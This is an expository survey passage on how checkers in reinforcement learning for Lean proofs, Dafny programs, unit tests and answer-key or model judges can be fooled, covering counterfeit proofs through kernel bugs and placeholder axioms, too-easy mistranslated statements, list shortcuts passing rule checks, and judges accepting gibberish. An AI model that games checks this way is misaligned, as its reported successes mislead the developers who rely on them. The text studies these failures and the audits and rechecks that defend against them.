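Lean can report every axiom that a theorem depends on. This report reveals the hidden placeholder in the DeepSeek proofs, any axiom the model adds, and the extra axiom that marks a compiled calculation, such as the one in the Trail of Bits proof. AlphaProof's harness allows only Lean's three usual axioms. The report is easy to produce, but Lean generates it inside the same software that the model's file may have altered, and it does not cover changes to definitions.

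Developers can also forbid risky tactics, above all compiled calculation, which seems common enough for a ban to matter. For example, Wang and colleagues print a sample proof outline that uses compiled calculation to show that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24, which Lean can easily confirm without it. But a ban also rules out some legitimate proofs that depend on very large calculations.

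A stronger defence is to export the finished proof and check it again in a separate process, preferably with another kernel, so that programs in the model's file cannot interfere with the second check. The tool comparator combines this with a restricted list of axioms and works from a reference file that holds the intended statement without a proof. In a December 2025 thread (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), Jason Rute wrote that comparator was "at best, in beta" and that AI systems had so far rarely exploited Lean's quirks. A few days later, participants in another thread (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026) discussed a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had passed a similar tool, SafeVerify, and one of them called comparator's approach safer. By July, the Lean manual recommended comparator for proofs that might be dishonest.

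Comparator might have caught the DeepSeek counterfeits. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list that bug among the problems comparator does not address, but Bodla and Yang detected the counterfeits by their dependence on the placeholder axiom, which comparator's list of permitted axioms should exclude. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the exploit of the Collatz bug worked even through comparator and advises users to update nanoda too. The public comparator website now runs nanoda by default.

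Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* uses seven tiny Lean files to show that these defences cover different faults. All seven build without errors, but six contain a trick. Reading the axiom report exposes two of the six, and rechecking with a separate kernel exposes another. The remaining three pass every automatic check, and only a person who reads the definitions will notice the trick. Harnesses that compare submissions with a trusted problem file, as LongCat's now does, can catch such changes when the model makes them, but not when the trusted file is itself wrong. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) reports an experiment in which six kernel checks all accepted a proof of a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture.

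Rechecking has become easier since the summer. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox, optionally with four additional kernels. One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof of its own consistency, which shows that every set of definitions and theorems it accepts has a model in set theory. Anthropic's Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes of the Collatz kind in con-leche, provided that the set theory is consistent and the official kernel checked the proof correctly. A bug in the compiler that builds con-leche could still introduce errors, so the developers also produced a version in the programming language Rust, whose compiler is unlikely to share the bug.

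Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Most training proofs are tiny by comparison, so checking every accepted proof a second time seems practical, at least before the proof enters the training data. But De Moura notes that some projects exceed 50 million lines, and that the current method of exporting and rechecking does not scale to that size.

### Repair and continued search

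There is good reason to treat these faults as temporary. Each had a specific cause, and once developers fix it, that exploit stops working for everyone who upgrades. Lean's developers also turn known exploits into tests for other kernels. A reward based on human preferences can't be repaired this way, because no program can define exactly what people should have preferred. The number of trusted parts is also limited, and formal verification has begun to reduce it.

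But after every repair, training still samples millions of files and reinforces whatever passes, so even a very rare exploit has many chances to appear. Wang and colleagues derived their nine patterns from cheating they had already seen, so a new kind might pass. Their parser is also separate from Lean's, and the two could parse an unusual file differently. Checking the exported proof avoids that risk because the checker does not interpret the source text.

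LongCat's developers noticed the problem because the pass rate jumped. An exploit that works only on a few hard problems would cause no such jump and would look like ordinary progress. The invalid DeepSeek proofs came from this kind of exploit, which added a handful of solutions on a benchmark where the model solved few problems. To find such proofs, developers have to audit the accepted proofs even when the training curve looks normal.

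Accepted counterfeits can also remain after developers fix the fault. Expert iteration with retained data keeps them in the training set and reuses them in every later round. Because the proofs are formal, developers can run the repaired check on all the stored proofs and delete those that fail. Cleaning the model is harder, since it has learned from the counterfeits. LongCat's developers had to discard the steps after the jump, and their model still produced some counterfeits afterwards. Developers also build new provers from old ones. For example, all three roles in SGS began as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. A project that starts from an existing prover therefore needs a harness that blocks any tricks that prover learned.

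Xena rejects both the view that a proof checked by Lean is certainly correct and the view that kernel bugs and reward hacking make checking nearly worthless. In training, the value of a check depends on when it happens. An audit before a scientific announcement can expose a fake proof, but by then the model may have learned to write more like it. The strictest practical check should therefore run inside the training loop, before the model is rewarded.

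## Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Even if the harness has no gaps and the kernel has no bugs, an accepted proof can prove the wrong statement, because the kernel never receives the informal problem. If someone attaches the same Lean file to two exam questions with different meanings, the kernel returns the same result both times, although the file can correctly formalize at most one of them.

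### Three translations of one theorem

According to the extreme value theorem, a continuous function on a closed interval [a, b] reaches a maximum somewhere in that interval. Here is a faithful Lean version, without its proof:

```
theorem evt (f : ℝ → ℝ) (a b : ℝ) (hab : a ≤ b)
    (hf : ContinuousOn f (Set.Icc a b)) :
    ∃ c ∈ Set.Icc a b, ∀ x ∈ Set.Icc a b, f x ≤ f c
```

In Lean, Set.Icc a b is the closed interval from a to b. The last line means that at some point c in the interval, the function's value is at least as large as its value at every x in the interval.

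A translator could easily leave out the assumption a ≤ b, because textbooks take it for granted when they write [a, b]. In Lean, the interval from 1 to 0 is empty, so it contains no point c, and the theorem is false without the assumption.

A translator could also swap the two halves of the last line:

```
∀ x ∈ Set.Icc a b, ∃ c ∈ Set.Icc a b, f x ≤ f c
```

Now c may depend on x, and choosing c = x proves the theorem in one line, even for functions that aren't continuous. All three versions compile, but a filter that keeps only proved statements treats them differently:

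| Version | True? | What a proof needs | Result of filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Yes | Continuity and a property of closed intervals | Kept if the prover succeeds |
| Without a ≤ b | No | No proof exists | Discarded |
| Halves swapped | Yes | One line | Almost always kept |

Adding an assumption to a theorem or weakening its conclusion generally makes it easier to prove, while dropping an assumption or strengthening the conclusion makes it harder to prove and often false. Filtering by proof therefore removes many translations that are stronger than the original statement but keeps nearly all that are weaker.

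Keeping only the statements that a prover can prove biases the training data towards mistranslations that are too easy. Suppose that out of 100 translations, 70 are faithful, 20 are false and 10 are too easy. A prover that proves 30% of the faithful statements, 90% of the too-easy ones and none of the false ones leaves 21 faithful translations and 9 too-easy ones, so the too-easy share rises from 10% to 30%. On harder problems, where the prover proves only 5% of the faithful statements but still 90% of the too-easy ones, the too-easy share is 72%. The bias is worst at the limit of the prover's ability, where new training data is most valuable.

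A proof of a too-easy statement is still a correct proof, so a prover trained on it learns valid mathematics, though less than its developers may think. Group scoring also drops any statement that every attempt proves, which removes many trivial ones. Such a proof does more harm when people take it as an answer to the original question.

### Defects in the benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such defects in 13 releases of five benchmarks. They wrote programs that search Lean statements for risky patterns. For each division, for example, a program has Lean try to prove that the divisor can't be zero, and reports a finding if Lean fails. Some findings come with a certificate, such as a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions contradict each other.

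| Benchmark | Releases | Statements, with repeats | Findings | Certified defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 |
| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

These counts are not error rates, because two of the miniF2F releases contain the same statements divided into different subsets, and one statement can trigger several warnings. Many warnings are also harmless, because another part of the statement already rules out the problem. When the researchers had a language model review the ProverBench warnings, it dismissed 35% of them. Half of the certified defects seem to be improper axioms, all in ProverBench. But these programs can't detect a mistranslation that has no other defect, such as the swapped version of the extreme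 value theorem, so a low count doesn't show that a benchmark is sound.

Most findings concern Lean's arithmetic conventions. Lean gives operations a value even where mathematicians leave them undefined. Dividing by zero gives 0, the square root of a negative number is 0, and subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. In one FormalMath problem, M is the set of numbers a² + 1 and N is the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. In ordinary arithmetic, M is {2, 5, 10, 17, …} and N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, so N contains M. The Lean version uses natural numbers, and for b = 1, 2 and 3 the subtraction b² − 4b gives 0 instead of a negative number. N then becomes {5, 10, 17, …} and M contains N, so the formal statement is false even though its formula matches the original symbol for symbol.

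Other defects are omissions. A 1983 Olympiad problem requires proving an inequality and finding when equality holds, but several releases of miniF2F include only the inequality.

Even auditors can misjudge a statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticize a ProofNet exercise in linear algebra for omitting the textbook's assumption that the vector space is finite-dimensional, which they consider necessary. But the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions, because the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, implies that every subspace has a complement. The Lean version is therefore more general than the textbook exercise, and a proof of it also proves the exercise.

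Benchmark defects can raise or lower provers' scores. The researchers corrected 20 problems with certified defects by hand. The original versions were unprovable, so both provers they tested had solved none of them. After correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Correcting ProofNet's weakened statements, however, lowered the tested provers' scores. When a benchmark contains both unprovable and weakened statements, their effects can partly cancel.

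Papers often don't specify which release of a benchmark they used, so the miniF2F scores that earlier sections give for different provers may be based on slightly different problems. Comparisons within one training run are less affected.

### Erdős Problem 124

In November 2025, Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for Problem 124 on a website that collects the open questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem had been open for almost 30 years, but the version Aristotle proved turned out to be easy.

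The problem is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of distinct powers of a few whole numbers d, called bases, whenever the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 meet this condition, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

If the powers may include d⁰ = 1, the answer follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. The criterion applies to the list of all the powers in increasing order, with a 1 for each base. If no term exceeds the sum of all earlier terms by more than 1, then every positive integer is a sum of terms from the list. For any power x on the list, the powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The total over all the bases is at least x − 1, so the condition holds.

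The original version, in *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (Burr, Erdös and colleagues, 1996), excludes 1 and other small powers and requires that the bases have no common factor. This short argument then fails because the list no longer starts with 1.

It is debatable whether anyone mistranslated the problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the case a misformalization. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, disagreed. In the discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), he wrote that the Lean statement correctly expresses a question Erdős asked in two 1997 problem collections, and that the proof does not appear to address the harder version. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as explaining that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis. Bloom also thought that Erdős might have miswritten the problem,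 but called this speculation.

If so, the Lean statement matched the text, but the text misstated what Erdős meant. Comparing the two would not have revealed the mistake, and only someone who knew the 1996 paper could have caught it.

### Model judges and human readers

The simplest test of faithfulness is to ask a language model whether the formal and informal versions of a statement match. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried this on 92 problems with known labels. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real.

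*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) sets a more demanding test. Its benchmark, FaithAlign, contains 460 pairs of informal and Lean statements, with the surrounding textbook material. A model must match phrases in the text to parts of the Lean code and mark each mismatch. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models at finding defects, scored 47.8% on a measure that combines missed defects and false alarms. It found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective items. When the researchers withheld material needed to settle the meaning, the best model recognized only 28.2% of the cases in which no verdict was possible. Models usually gave a definite answer anyway.

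Experts also make such mistakes. One statement in the published ProofNet benchmark allowed only complex numbers where the textbook allows real or complex ones. A later team of experts judged it unfaithful and corrected it.

A system can make human review easier by translating its Lean code back into plain language. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) does this for students, who can then see how the system interpreted each step of their proofs without reading Lean. But a language model writes this translation too, so the translation can hide an error in the code.

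### Tests that use proofs

Other tests rely on Lean for part of the judgement. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, judge a candidate statement by what follows from it and what implies it. A language model uses the informal problem to write test statements, some of which should follow from the problem and some of which should not. The system translates these into Lean and checks whether the candidate statement has the expected logical relations to them.

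On 2,183 pairs of informal and formal statements, some with controlled errors such as swapped quantifiers, this method caught 89.6% of the unfaithful statements and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. Model judges caught 63.3%, and checking only whether the statement compiles caught 41.2%. Using the method's score to choose among candidate translations cut a formalizer's rate of unfaithful output by 47%.

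The method has a logical weakness, however, because any two theorems imply each other. A prover can ignore the assumption and prove the conclusion directly. By this standard, even the trivial version of the extreme value theorem is equivalent to the real one. The test can separate them only because it limits Lean to 30 seconds and a few standard tactics, which are often not enough to prove a hard theorem from scratch. A stronger prover would therefore make the test worse at telling true statements apart. The test statements also pass through a translator, which may repeat its original mistake.

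In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) test whether formalizers preserve errors. They took 12,784 correct steps from worked solutions and had a language model write a false version of each. A faithful formalizer should turn the correct steps into true statements and the false ones into false statements. A prover then tries to prove or refute each formalized statement.

Many formalizers silently corrected the false steps. One step involved a number x with 3ˣ = 5. A formalizer called Kimina made x a real number in the correct version, but made it a natural number when the researchers changed a 45 to 51 to make the step false. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption was contradictory and the false step could be proved from it.

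Of four fine-tuned formalizers, the one from the Goedel-Prover-V2 project translated correct steps best, but on the three harder problem sets it also turned more false steps into provable statements than the others did. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did this less often. Cornish and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned models learned to produce provable statements, though the general-purpose models are also much larger.

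The size of the effect depends on how the researchers create the errors. The share of false steps that became provable rose by 9 to 11 percentage points for the Goedel formalizer on the harder sets when they used simple automatic edits instead of a language model. Some of this rise may come from edits that left the step true, such as changing "17 is odd" to "13 is odd".

This test checks only truth and falsity. A formalizer that translated every correct step as 0 = 0 and every false one as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

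### When two answers pass

Many problems ask for a single number, so a faithful formal statement of such a problem should allow only one answer. Lin, Zhang and colleagues use this as a test in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (October 2026). They leave a blank for the answer in the formal statement, and if Lean accepts proofs for two different values, the statement must be wrong.

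One of their examples is the problem of how many children can share 12 candies if each gets 4. The formalizer left out the 4 and required only a number that divides 12, so Lean accepted both 3 and 6.

The researchers trained two small provers to look for such cases. A proof that worked for one listed answer received a reward of 1, and one that worked for two or more received 2. They then tested statements written by three open formalizers for problems with a unique answer. Lean accepted at least one answer for 46% of the statements and two different answers for 5.4%, so at least 12% of the statements with an accepted answer were unfaithful. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the formalizer, the test flagged 1.8% of problems.

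Across all their experiments, the researchers collected 225 flagged statements, 6.1% of those tested, and showed them to two model judges. Both judges recognized 187 as unfaithful, but both called 17 others faithful. The judges changed their verdicts on those 17 once the researchers told them that two answers had passed.

A flag is strong evidence of an error, but the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that the formal statement is correct. If the formalizer had written 12 − 4 instead of 12 ÷ 4, only the wrong answer 8 would have passed, and the test would not have flagged the error. The prover may also fail to find a second answer that exists. The test does not apply to theorems without an answer to fill in, such as the extreme value theorem.

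### Whether errors compound

In most of the prover runs described earlier, a badly translated statement affects only its own proofs. The statements mostly use definitions from Mathlib, which people wrote and many others rely on. When models write the definitions too, errors can spread further because later theorems depend on those definitions.

Feng, Pu and colleagues saw this happen in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (June 2026), when they used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 to translate most of a logic textbook into about 85,000 lines of Lean. One rule in the book's definition of a proof system allows a step from a claim about y to the same claim about everything, provided that y does not appear in the other assumptions. The book gives this condition at the end of a long definition, and the model left it out. Without it, the rules lead from "if y is even, then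 y is even" to "if y is even, then every number is even".

Lean accepted the definition because it was well formed. Later, a model repeatedly failed to prove a theorem about the system and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. The researchers describe a pattern in which models work around a bad definition instead of correcting it, and then build more unfaithful statements on it. Repairing these errors meant undoing all the work that depended on them. Experts spent about six person-months on the project and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems.

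Even a small error rate matters when a theorem depends on many declarations. One early theorem in the book depends on 79 Lean declarations. If each had an independent 99% chance of being faithful, the chance that all of them were would be only 45%.

In this study, errors accumulated within one library, not over rounds of training. They could also accumulate over rounds if developers also trained the formalizer on its own statements, keeping only those the prover could prove. In the earlier example, the prover proves 30% of faithful statements and 90% of too-easy ones. If the formalizer reproduced the accepted mixture exactly and the prover did not improve, the odds of a too-easy statement would triple every round. Too-easy statements would make up 30% of the accepted ones after one round, 56% after two and 79% after three. The silent corrections in FaithformBench are consistent with this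 kind of selection, but Cornish and colleagues tested finished formalizers and did not follow them over successive rounds.

### Provers as detectors of bad statements

Provers also help find these errors. They can disprove false statements, as DeepSeek-Prover did during training, or look for a contradiction among a theorem's assumptions. An earlier version of one CombiBench problem contained the assumption that no number smaller than N is a period of a certain sequence. Lean counts 0 as a period of every sequence, so the assumption could never hold and the theorem was trivially true.

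In research mathematics, Aristotle's short proof also drew attention to the two versions of Erdős Problem 124, and AI work on other Erdős problems exposed a missing assumption in Problem 56 and a condition on the wrong variable in Problem 480. Developers can also screen statements before training starts, as Bailey and colleagues did for SGS, removing about a third of the statements they had sampled.

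As provers improve, they should find more of the false statements, and too-easy statements should make up a smaller share of accepted proofs because more faithful statements pass. But ordinary training rewards a proof of a too-easy statement as a success. Someone has to notice that the proof is suspiciously short, and many faithful problems also have short proofs. The two-answer test avoids this problem by rewarding the prover for exposing the error, but it works only for problems with a unique answer.

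Failed proofs are also ambiguous, because the fault may be in the proof attempt or in the definitions and theorem statement. The textbook project searched for counterexamples to its definitions and theorems before attempting the proofs that depended on them. Its early checks still missed the incomplete rule, and a human expert had to trace the failed proofs back to it.

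## How far checking helps outside formal mathematics

Few tasks outside formal mathematics have a checker as strict as Lean's kernel. Developers use whatever automatic check a task allows, and these checks test very different amounts of what people want from an answer:

| Checker | What it tests | What can pass wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Program proof | Whether a program meets a written specification on every input | A program that meets an incomplete specification |
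| Unit tests | Whether a program gives the right output on a few chosen inputs | A program that fails on other inputs |
| Answer matching | Whether the final answer agrees with an answer key | A right answer reached by bad reasoning |
| Learned judge | Whether a language model considers the response correct | Anything that happens to sway the judge |

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors. Answer matching errs mostly by rejecting correct answers, while unit tests and learned judges err mostly by accepting wrong ones, though there are exceptions in each group. Wrong rejections reduce the amount of training data, but wrong acceptances put errors into it.

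### Program proofs and their specifications

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer writes a specification next to the program, and the verifier tries to prove that the program meets it on every possible input. Here is a specification for sorting a list of integers, with a program that passes:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
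{
  b := [];
}
```

The "ensures" line requires that no number in the output b is larger than a later one. An empty list satisfies this, so the verifier accepts a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list. Requiring an output of the same length wouldn't be enough, because a list of zeros is sorted too. The missing condition is multiset(b) == multiset(a), which requires b to contain the same numbers as the input a, each the same number of times. Even with this condition added, the specification doesn't limit running time.

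This is the programming counterpart of a formal statement that is too easy. It is probably harder to avoid, because people who ask for a program usually leave much of what they want unstated, whereas a textbook theorem has most of its assumptions written out.

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 programming problems with Dafny specifications. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, where 1 means that every program verifies. But many of the logged programs were only a line long. For a problem about packing cowbells, Dafny correctly accepted a program that returned 0, because the specification required only that the result be at least zero. For another about the area of a farm, it correctly accepted a program that called a helper function, supplied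 with the problem, that already computed the answer.

Tan inspected only five problems in this way, so we don't know how much of the reward came from such shortcuts. Tan then had a language model rate a larger collection for faithfulness, leaked solutions and difficulty, and kept 1,149 of 2,334 problems. In a new run on those problems, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. Some of that drop probably reflects a new output format and harder problems, since the filter also removed the easiest ones. A larger model that could read Dafny's error messages and try up to four times ended with 31% of the held-out problems verified.

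### Leaky test suites

Unit tests check a program against examples instead of a specification. The MBPP programming problems, which Amin and colleagues also used, come with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about a hundred more per problem.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how gaps in the original tests affect training. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 problems, rewarding one copy by the original tests and the other by the extra tests. Zhang preregistered the main analyses and repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

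The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the two copies of the model scored within 0.20 points of each other on held-out problems. The analysis indicated that a true gap of more than 0.75 points was unlikely. Both copies had improved on the starting model.

Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that about half were wrong, while others failed because of quirks in the test suites. These false acceptances didn't become more common as training went on, even when Zhang doubled the length of training. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and they looked like real attempts to solve particular problems. The model may have had no general trick to learn for getting wrong programs accepted.

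The experiment used small models and short training, so stronger models might do more damage. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of tests used to check repairs to real software. For 28.5% of the sampled problems, an automated attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests.

### Lists instead of rules

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that did allow a general trick. A model reads descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". People can write the same rule in many ways, so the checker ignores the wording and tests only whether the answer gives every train in the problem the right label. A list such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound" passes this test without containing any rule.

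To expose the lists, Helff and colleagues give every train and car a new name, leave colours and other properties alone, and apply the model's original answer to the renamed problem. The red-car rule still works, but a list of the old names no longer matches anything. They call an answer a shortcut if it passes on the original problem but fails on the renamed one.

The table shows results on the 250 hardest of their 1,000 problems:

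| Model | Solved with a rule that survives renaming | Passed only by a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0% |

GPT-5 nano would have received credit for about three quarters of these problems under the original check. Shortcuts were rare on easy problems and became more common when GPT-5 mini had more computing time to reason.

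Some shortcuts had the form of a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1, or car 1_1", and so on through the list. The model may have used this form only because the problem asked for a rule, though Helff and colleagues interpret it as a sign of pressure towards concealment.

They also argue that only models trained with RLVR use shortcuts, since none of the others did. The comparison of finished models supports this only weakly. OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods in full, so the classification of its models is partly a guess, and two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR used no shortcuts either. OLMo-3.1, which was trained the same way for longer, used a few.

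A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues gives much better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the original check and the other with the check on renamed problems, and scored both copies with both checks. For the copy rewarded with the original check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Its score on the original check then kept climbing while its score on renamed problems stalled, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. For the copy rewarded with the check on renamed problems, the gap stayed near zero.

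A better check removed the incentive, at least for this trick, but renaming wouldn't catch every list. An answer that described each eastbound train by all the properties of its cars would still pass after renaming, and it would be useless on a new train.

### Answer keys and learned judges

A checker with an answer key is harder to trick, because the response has to contain one particular answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based programs that compare mathematical answers with a key. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. But on average they rejected 14% of correct answers, usually because the answer was written in a different form from the key. For example, a program may not recognize "3 hours" as the same answer as "180 minutes". The programs rejected more correct answers from stronger models, because those models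 solved problems whose answers are harder to match.

Huang and colleagues then added a small language model to judge the answers that the rules rejected. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with this combination, compared with 55.0% when trained with the rules alone.

Next they fine-tuned the judge, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but training with it went worse. After about 450 steps, the judge's rewards jumped, while the rewards GPT-4o would have given the same answers did not, and later fell steeply. The model had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long gibberish, and the judge accepted both. The best version from that run scored only 55.6%.

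The original judge never had this problem during training, although it also accepted many nonsense answers when the researchers tested it directly. They suspect the model being trained was too weak to find such answers. Another judge, which gives a verdict without writing its reasoning, rejected nearly all of them. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

Developers can look for some of these faults before training begins. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, feeds deliberately wrong responses to a verifier and records which ones pass. One open-source answer checker accepted ten responses that mentioned the right number without presenting it as the final answer. This method finds only the kinds of error that someone thought to try, and a model can still come across others during training.

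### When false acceptances take over

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* derives a condition under which training makes false acceptances more common. The derivation assumes that the verifier never changes, that it accepts every correct response, and that training follows the exact gradient of the average reward.

Divide the responses into correct ones (G), false acceptances (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, let s be the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. If q is the share of accepted responses that are false, then q grows exactly when

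(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The second term, which the paper calls hack bias, is never negative. It arises because false acceptances contribute to the reward in proportion to their share, so training reinforces a trick more strongly if it is already common. The first term, called leakage, can have either sign. It is positive when the features that distinguish correct responses from rejected ones are even more pronounced in false acceptances. For example, if correct answers tend to be shorter than rejected ones, and false acceptances are shorter still, training favours short answers and so boosts false acceptances the most.

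The condition is simple for a model with one problem, three possible answers (one of each kind) and a separate adjustable score for each answer. The first term is −1 and the second is 2q, so q grows only if it is above one half. This means false acceptances take over if they start in the majority and otherwise dwindle. In a real model, all problems share the same parameters, so a trick can take over from a much smaller initial share.

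The share of all responses that are correct can rise even as q, the share of accepted responses that are wrong, grows. If acceptance rises from 20% to 60% while q rises from 10% to 30%, the correct share rises from 18% to 42%. If acceptance then reaches 90% and q reaches 70%, the correct share falls to 27%. In the paper's simulations, correctness rose throughout when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when q started at 30%, and fell from the beginning when q started at 50%.

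The paper also proves that no record of training can reveal the problem by itself. If every accepted response is correct in one case and some are wrong in another, but the verifier gives the same rewards in both, training proceeds in the same way. The responses, rewards and gradients then have the same distribution, so a monitor that uses only this record will raise the alarm equally often in both cases. People can still treat a sudden jump in reward as a reason to investigate, as LongCat's developers did, but they then have to judge the responses by other means.

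### Correcting training with audits

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* addresses the problem by auditing some of the accepted responses to find out whether they are really correct. Each training step then also lowers the probability of responses that failed the audit, after removing any part of this correction that would change how fast acceptance rises. Since every accepted response is either correct or incorrect, any probability the correction takes from the incorrect ones goes to the correct ones.

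The guarantee requires the audits to cover every false acceptance the model produces and the correction to outweigh the effect of the reward. In practice, partial audits may still work if the errors they find resemble the ones they miss.

The paper tests this on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that had the right ending but was otherwise wrong, so copying the hint always passed. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. The share of correct responses was 97.2% with audits of every accepted response and 95.2% with audits of a random quarter of them.

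Auditing is easy in this case because the researchers planted a single trick and could recognize it perfectly. It is harder when a task has no better check. Where a slow but strict check exists, such as the hundred extra tests per problem in Zhang's experiment, running it on a sample may be enough.

### Imperfect checks that still helped

An incomplete check can still support several rounds of recursive training. In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025), Costello, Guo and colleagues had Gemma-2-2B solve school mathematics problems, kept solutions with the right final answer without checking the reasoning, and fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of them per round. The table shows the percentage of 500 test problems the model solved.

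| Training | 1 attempt | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 76.0 |
| Human solutions | 45.5 | 83.0 |
| Own solutions, no filter, one round | 45.1 | 71.6 |
| Own correct solutions, round 1 | 52.5 | 83.0 |
| Round 2 | 56.0 | 83.0 |
| Round 3 | 56.9 | 83.2 |
| Round 4 | 57.6 | 83.2 |

Costello and colleagues replaced the training data in every round and continued training from the latest model, which kept improving. Most of the prover runs described earlier kept old data or went back to an earlier model, so this experiment comes closer to testing the filter alone. Four rounds are too few to rule out a later decline, and the unfiltered comparison lasted only one round.

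Part of the improvement may come from learning the answer format, since the scoring required an exact form. This could explain why even unfiltered training raised the score with one attempt. With 20 attempts, however, unfiltered training lowered the score, while filtered training raised it. After the first round, the filtered model became more reliable but solved hardly any additional problems. On harder programming problems, the gains were small, with the one-attempt score rising from 0.90% to 1.14%.

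Other checks are much worse than this and still do little harm if their mistakes are random. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. The model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% with correct rewards. In another experiment, the researchers planted a fault that let wrong answers pass if they contained the word "python", and the success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the same kind of fault worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and repeat the error. Zhang's leaky tests and the earlier calculation for random and systematic mistakes both fit this pattern.

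Models differ in how well they tolerate random errors. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed when the rewards were wrong for 30% of questions. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family. One Qwen model gained 21 points on a benchmark from completely random rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, and some suspect that the model had seen the benchmark before. Some reports that a poor check was good enough may therefore be due to an unusual model.

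### Abilities that no checker tests

Even a perfect check applies only to the problems in training. A model that learns to write better proofs may improve at other tasks, stay the same (a failure to transfer) or lose abilities it had before (active harm).

LongCat's developers checked for harm by comparing their prover with Meituan's earlier general reasoning model on eight tests of ordinary mathematics, science and programming. The prover scored 0.4 to 2.6 points lower on six of them and about half a point higher on the other two. The developers consider this small loss acceptable in exchange for better formal proofs. Some of the differences may be due to chance, and others may come from training changes unrelated to proofs. All eight tests also have definite answers, so they don't measure the effect on conversation or writing.

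*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tests more than 20 open reasoning models, all strong in mathematics, on a wider range of abilities, including other kinds of reasoning, answering questions in conversation and following instructions. Gains in mathematics carried over to other areas in some models but not in others. The models' developers used different methods and data, so better mathematics evidently doesn't guarantee either outcome.

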